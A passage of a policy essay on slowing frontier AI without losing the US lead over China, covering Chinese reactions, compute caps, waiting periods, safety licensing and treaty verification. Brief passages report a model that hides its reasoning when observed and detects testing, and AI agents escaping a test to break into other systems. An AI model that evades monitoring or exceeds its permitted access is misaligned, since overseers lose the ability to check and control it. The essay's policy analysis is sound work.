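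Qian's explanation is partly psychological, which makes it hard to test. Wanting a margin of safety isn't irrational, given how much estimates of the American lead vary, but the margin can be stated as a number. Someone who believes the lead is between four and nine months, and wants to stay at least two months ahead, can accept a delay of two months. Johnson, Sacks and Trump have not said how large a lead would be enough. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think.

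Chinese companies have sometimes sounded more worried about falling behind than American ones. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned in January 2026 that China had only a slim chance of catching up. They may have been asking for more support, but their warning is more consistent with China's shortage of chips than talk of a Chinese victory is.

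### The Chinese response

China's government did not welcome the call for a slowdown. On September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance of AI. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit".

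*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in *Global Times*, another state newspaper, quotes Chinese experts who say there is no real difference between Amodei and Johnson because both want to contain China and keep America dominant. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would actually slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going.

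Two days later, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) attributed a commercial motive to Amodei's essay, which had appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. The company had recently agreed to buy computing power worth $35 billion from one supplier and $45 billion from another, and had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. One analyst accused the leading companies, much as Sacks had, of seeking rules that would protect their lead.

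The charge of containment is partly right. In his essay, Amodei asks for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, and says openly that democracies should keep as large a lead as possible. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that he wants China to stay behind while the Americans take their time. But Ma's prediction now looks wrong, since OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days that same month and Anthropic postponed its next model in November. A wish to contain China also doesn't explain why so many of the companies' employees asked for the means to slow down.

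Chinese leaders also take the danger more seriously than these reactions suggest. In June, Premier Li Qiang warned of "losing control" of technology if governance failed to keep up, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks Beijing accepts that AI carries risks but not that China's own progress is the problem.

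### The forum in Hong Kong

Senior Chinese advisers gave a fuller answer on December 2, at a forum organised by universities in Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore. Two days earlier, Amodei and Altman had published new essays saying that their companies had slowed some of their work. Gao Wen, who heads the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, replied, "Development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as opposing restrictions imposed "because of one concern or another".

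Gao and the other speakers did accept some controls. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Gao would restrict AI systems that can go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted companies to be required to report incidents, and wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident. Gong said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, and cited civil aviation as an industry that combines strict safety rules with innovation.

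These concessions go further than the headlines suggest. Gao's exception covers much of what worries Amodei, who mainly fears AI that builds its own successors. Gong's comparison is also awkward for opponents of regulation in Washington. Aviation authorities approve a new aircraft before it carries passengers, and applying that literally to AI would be close to the "FDA for AI" that Sacks says would lose the race.

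Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that a difficulty with Gao's approach is that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If so, a rule that applied only to models already known to be dangerous would often come too late.

The speakers advise the Chinese government but don't make its policy, and Gao, whose laboratory trains AI models, would benefit from fewer restrictions. Still, their remarks suggest that the government would be more open to a proposal to report accidents, or to limit AI that changes its own goals, than to a proposal to slow down.

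### How each side supplies the other's evidence

Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. The next day, Qi's article cited that remark, and Bessent's about staying ahead, as signs that the whole American debate was about containing China. Sacks, attacking Amodei, accused the AI companies of trying to capture their regulators, and *Global Times* quoted him to show that Americans, too, saw ulterior motives behind the slowdown. People in Washington can now quote Gao in the same way, as proof that China won't wait.

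Each side quotes selectively. Johnson also said that the companies were free to slow down, and that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping needed to make commitments to each other. Gao also accepted limits on some systems. A reader who saw only the quoted parts would think that neither country had any interest in restraint.

Both sides can also use a narrow gap to support their arguments. Qi's article cites a Stanford figure that puts the best Chinese models 2.7% behind the best American ones, and presents it as the reason for American anxiety. Americans who want fewer rules can cite the same figure to argue that there is no time to lose. Neither side has much reason to mention that a few percentage points on a test can represent months of progress.

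### Can talk of a race create one?

Talk of an AI race between the United States and China began before the two countries were in close competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, dates it to China's national AI plan of 2017. Within a year, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies. The US Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer argues that talk of a race misrepresents what China wants from AI, damages policy in both countries and makes cooperation harder.

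The claim that the United States and China are racing could come true in a few steps. American officials say they must beat China, and they restrict its access to chips. Chinese officials conclude that America wants to hold their country back, so they spend more on their own chips and models. Americans then take this spending as proof that China was racing all along. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safe make the other feel less safe.

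Research shows that American companies used talk of a race with China and profited from it, but it is harder to show that this talk made China go faster. It did affect Chinese diplomacy. DigiChina's *Forum* describes American companies' warnings about China as part of the background to Xi's speech at a Shanghai conference in July, where Beijing offered the world a different model of AI development. But after nine years of race talk, China's published plans still emphasize using AI more than reaching AGI first.

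The rivalry could escalate further if one side feared it was about to lose permanently. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt the companies' work. A very large American lead could therefore be more dangerous than a modest one.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is the best-known case of a race that began with a mistaken fear. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American politicians and air force officers warned that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped US intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the United States was ahead.

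The missile gap is an imperfect comparison for AI. Hardly anyone claims that China's best models are ahead now, so the fear is of losing a lead. Anyone can test a public model, while only governments could count missiles. American companies would also keep hurrying if nobody mentioned China, because they compete with each other. But Kennedy's government kept building missiles after learning that the gap was in America's favour, and eventually deployed 1,000 of one type, the Minuteman. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and then built more long-range missiles until it had more than the United States.

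## Ways to slow down without being overtaken

Under Amodei's limit, democracies can slow down by at most the lead their companies have over China's. A seven-month lead would allow American companies to stop completely for seven months. If they instead continued at half speed while Chinese companies worked at full speed, the lead would last 14 months, during which the American companies would do seven months' worth of work. Either way, when the lead ran out, they would be seven months behind where they could have been.

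Amodei believes that tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft could widen the US lead over China over the next three to five years, according to Kumari. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the lead at four to eight months but estimates that China, with less to copy, would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A year is the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation.

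### Amodei's three steps

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposes three steps, which need not follow in strict order. In the first, each frontier company gives outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Competitors could then believe a promise to slow down without relying on the company's word. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. The White House has encouraged similar steps, and Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

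Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express), Aditya Sinha objects that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas an AI company would invite and contract its own evaluators and keep a narrow power to redact. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this by calling for compulsory tests by government agencies or organisations they license.

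The second step is for AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Sinha describes four levels of ambition for the third step, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. The levels in between include joint testing for severe risks, a global standards body and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

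Amodei thinks any agreement between countries to restrict AI needs strong verification, unless it is so narrow that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. A ban on AI-designed germs could work without much inspection, but a limit on how fast countries develop AI would need strong verification because a country that secretly ignored it might gain such an advantage.

The November essay also outlines a possible US law. Risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators would show how careful each company is. The law would also set a speed limit to stop AI from building its successors without human involvement, and rules for pacing the frontier as a whole. The government could block a model's training, its use inside the company or its release.

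### Competition law

Competitors can't simply agree to slow down, because US antitrust law generally forbids them to agree to limit their output. A good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had argued competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally challenging without government support, and he has asked for a waiver.

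A company can still slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic have briefly done. But Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back gives rivals a chance to win over its customers, investors and researchers.

Under a waiver, companies discussing how fast to develop AI could also discuss how to keep newcomers out. According to Sinha, a plan for the industry to regulate itself collapsed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called President Trump to say it would entrench the three leading companies. An American waiver also wouldn't bind the European Commission, which applies its own competition law to agreements that affect European markets. A law that sets the same limit for everyone avoids most of these problems, because each company can obey it without making an agreement with the others.

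### Limits on compute for research

The AI Futures Project suggests limiting how much of its compute a company can use to make models more capable. In its example, at least 70% goes to running existing models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. The company can still earn money from its existing models. Raising the share for outside customers to 100% would amount to a pause.

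Auditors inside the company would check how it used its chips. A company could try to evade the rule by having a customer generate training data and sell it back, so the rule would forbid it to buy AI-generated data or train on data from its customers' use of its models. It could also pass off ordinary research as safety research, which auditors would find hard to spot because most projects involve some of both. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used compute meant for safety research to improve its models would then supply all the compute but share the benefit with all its competitors.

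Competitors, including Chinese companies, would get any real advance from the published work for free. That is a good reason to start with the 5% of compute that the AI Futures Project suggests for safety and raise the share later.

How much of its lead a company loses depends on how strict the limit is. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would still improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on them, so in effect a tenth of the company's compute would go to making models more capable. If the company had been using 60% for this, it would have a sixth of its former research compute. By the square-root rule that follows from Parrack's figures, its progress would slow to about 40% of its former speed, and a seven-month lead would last about a year. By Parrack's reasoning, a milder limit might not reduce the lead at all. ChinaTalk expects restrictions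 of this general kind to use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

Governments could instead limit how fast companies' total compute grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how this would affect the length of tasks that AI can complete. If compute grew half as fast, so would task length. Mozilla estimated that task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so it would instead double every 11 months. The model assumes that better methods come from compute-heavy experiments. It rules out runaway improvement in software alone, though that possibility is one of the main reasons for wanting a slowdown.

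The Institute for Progress would slow automated AI research only after a company crossed a set threshold. The government would first specify which kinds of this research are likely to be dangerous, and at what level. A company that crossed that level would have an incentive to move compute and staff from this research to spreading existing AI or making the research safer. That way, the country would not use up its lead before the danger appeared. But somebody has to notice in time that a company has crossed the level, and METR and Anthropic found it hard to tell whether Anthropic's models had already crossed a similar threshold in July.

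### A waiting period before a model helps to build others

Under Amodei's speed limit, a developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Developers normally start using each new model to build its successor right away, so the rule would delay every round of recursive self-improvement.

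The faster AI is improving, the more such a rule slows it down. If AI made research ten times as fast, a 75-day-old model would be as outdated as a two-year-old model is at the ordinary pace. If AI speeds up research only slightly, the developer loses very little by waiting. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt recursive self-improvement will be rapid can accept the rule, since they expect it to have little effect.

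Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Like the group's other estimates, these are very uncertain medians. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small, which Lifland calls generous.

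Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant, so the real delay would probably be shorter than these estimates unless the agency added the steps together. The estimated delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up 50% to 70% of a seven-month lead if Chinese developers ignored the rule and continued at their current pace.

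Lifland wants a longer wait than Amodei proposes. An earlier proposal by the AI Futures Project would let companies do AI research only with models that had finished training about nine months before. The delay would also give people time to study a new model before it could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. That is easier than judging whether the model is safe, though much AI research is ordinary programming and so is hard to distinguish from other uses.

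The public could often use a new model before its developer's own researchers could. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage because society would have more time to respond. But Chinese developers could use the model too, and ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude in China. A Chinese company might be able to use Anthropic's newest model for research before Anthropic's own researchers could, unless Anthropic delayed the public release for as long as it delayed its own use.

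### Permission that depends on proven safety

Both methods slow down careful and careless work alike. Amodei would also have the government block the training or use of models above certain capability levels until safety and security improved to match.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something similar on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, because they think people could lose control of even an AI that pursued the right goals if it became far too capable for them to understand. Before a model crossed a limit, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The industry could raise the limits as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. At the first limit, the developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the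 models were doing, which OpenAI finds harder as models improve.

OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies keep improving their models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. That works only among companies that follow the standards. The Greek news site InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. As it stands, the proposal could protect OpenAI from being overtaken by Google but not by the Chinese developer Moonshot.

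The limits would depend partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually followed, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it gives one in five, its perplexity is 5, so lower is better.

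OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this measure eight days earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start. According to InfoCom, he acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect the gains from reasoning step by step. The second weakness is serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it any better at predicting text. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, and a limit would have to depend mainly on those tests.

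The AI Futures Project has described a version in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk of causing a permanent catastrophe, and the government sets a maximum, such as 1% a month for each of three companies. At that limit, the total risk would be about 42% over a year and a half, or about 60% if the slowdown stretched the dangerous period to two and a half years. The 1% figure is only an illustration, but the AI Futures Project chose one this high because it thinks the United States could not get the risk much lower by itself while staying ahead of China. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

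A risk limit rewards a company for using safer methods, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable, and slows it down only when it can't show that its work is safe. But it is the easiest of the three approaches to corrupt, because risk estimates depend on judgement. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

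Nobody has yet shown that assessors can judge whether a model is safe. When outside testers examined OpenAI's Astra, the model detected around half the time that it was being tested, according to Rodriguez. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when it knew that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A strict safety requirement would have stopped that release, and perhaps every comparable one until the tests improved. In August the AI Futures Project called a well-run version of this system ideal, but by December it was arguing that the system was not the right method for now and that limits on research compute were more promising.

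| Method | What it limits | Who checks | Time it buys | Possible cost in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | Share of compute used to improve models | Auditors with access to records of chip use | Depends on the cap | A good part of it under a strict cap, perhaps nothing under a mild one |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Use of new models to build others | Auditors who judge what counts as AI research | About two months before automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 before automated office work | Up to as many months as it buys |
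| Proof of safety | Training and use of models above set levels | Government agency or licensed assessors | As long as the proof takes | All of it, if the proof takes longer than the lead |

The methods also differ in when they gain time. A constant cap on compute gains most of it early, while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and researchers can study more capable models and get more help from them. It is confident that aggressive slowing should begin around when AI fully automates programming, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to begin now. Waiting saves the lead for when it matters most, but the government might change its mind or fail to notice when the time comes.

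### Pausing first and negotiating

The AI Futures Project considers all these domestic measures a poor substitute for an agreement with China. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research, and no American lead is that long. His group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

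The group's proposed agreement is Plan A, which it published in July. Axios' *First look* (2026) says the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Semafor's *View* describes a joint pause of a couple of years in frontier development, during which the economy could still grow quickly by using existing AI more. The article also says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale, because in it world leaders put politics and greed aside.

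Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks that halting and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. He prefers to adjust the speed as the risks change, but complains that nobody has agreed on what that means in practice.

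Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligence safe. If a year or two is enough, the United States could slow down for nearly that long without losing its lead. If it takes ten years, whether China agrees to slow down too matters much more than the choice among a compute cap, a waiting period and a safety test.

A pause before negotiations could use up the American lead before the two sides reach an agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that the lead would last about a year, and arms-control talks often take longer. The first agreements to limit American and Soviet strategic weapons took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. Every month of talks would shorten the American lead, so Beijing would have a reason to stall. The United States would still have leverage, because if the talks failed it could resume development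 with far more compute than China has. But American leaders would have to be willing to give up most of their lead before they knew whether the pause had worked, and Trump won't accept even a slight slowdown.

Sinha offers some support for pausing first. He describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader and a follower each choose whether to pause or race. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. Judging by the model, the way to escape this outcome is to make the follower more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips doesn't have the same effect. An American pause that involved sacrifice might persuade Chinese leaders that the danger was real, or that the Americans had made a mistake. Gao Wen's reaction to the much smaller delays of November makes the second seem more likely.

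### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Any agreement that limits the pace of AI also has to let each country check what the other is doing. Sinha cites the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. A satellite can count missile silos, but a data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions.

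*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for slowing down without being overtaken. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Both limits are low. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times the proposed maximum.

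To enforce the limits, inspectors would need to know where the world's AI chips are. Governments would combine sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, intelligence, tips from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored data centre. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10²² calculations and about two years to do 10²⁴, so a group that stayed under this threshold couldn't easily train anything above the limit.

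At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to confirm that companies were running existing models and not training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices in the chips could do some of this checking.

Governments can track new advanced chips from the factory because only a few companies can make them, but millions are already in use and would also have to be accounted for. ChinaTalk estimates that 1% of China's compute is equal to at least 25,000 H100s. If China hid that much, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred times the proposed limit, in less than seven weeks. Some of China's chips were smuggled in, which would make a full count difficult even if Beijing cooperated.

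Better methods would also make the limits less effective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about four years' time, a training run of 10²² calculations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. Another analysis from the same institute gives rates of 16- to 60-fold, which include gains from better data and would shorten the time to between 13 and 20 months. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research on more capable AI, and to use interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. Such a ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a single researcher can develop a good idea while leaving little evidence for inspectors to find.

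Scher and colleagues admit that under the plan the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and data centres. They believe racing to superintelligence would be more dangerous and more likely to concentrate power in a few hands.

Verifying an agreement would be easier if governments prepared for it. The AI Futures Project wants them to develop devices that monitor the connections between chips, and to find ways to alter data centres so that they can run models but not train them. Without this preparation, a hurried agreement might require both countries to shut down most of their AI chips for a time.

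A long pause could also become less stable over time. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses "tinder" to mean the compute that countries build up but may not use to advance AI, and the methods they have discovered but agreed not to apply. A country that broke the agreement could use both at once and might have superintelligence within a week. More countries and companies would become able to do this through the 2030s. Slow but continuous progress would leave less compute and fewer methods unused. The AI Futures Project would deter violations with a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

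### Other countries

An agreement between the United States and China alone would not last long. Scher and colleagues expect the next country to catch up within a couple of years. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and pressuring those that refuse, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going as far as disrupting a project if necessary.

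An agreement to slow down would have to include some countries from the start. Chinese companies train models in Malaysia, Taiwan's TSMC makes many of the most advanced chips, and Google DeepMind is based in Britain. A count of chips that left out Malaysian data centres would miss some of the computing power that matters most to ByteDance.

The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies can't see where many of the risks are, and that countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Sinha, who writes from India, says every measure meant to slow China also slows countries further behind. Their governments have little reason to help the United States protect its lead, but they could gain from an agreement that left them free to use existing AI.

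### Where the talks stand

Washington and Beijing made a small start around the Chinese state visit that Trump hosted in September 2026, when the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face, Washington could explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. The two governments would still need to agree on what to report, which is what Gong Ke asked for in Hong Kong.

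The hotline doesn't limit what either country develops. But Scher and colleagues also begin their plan with measures to build trust and share information, because arms control has usually grown in stages. China has been promoting its own global organisation for AI cooperation, and Semafor cites a CNBC report from the summer that Beijing was speeding up those plans.

The most ambitious timetable comes from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who called on countries on November 23 to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside tests "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web noted that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United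 States nor China signed it.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. According to his office, he will use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so he can put the proposal to both governments there.
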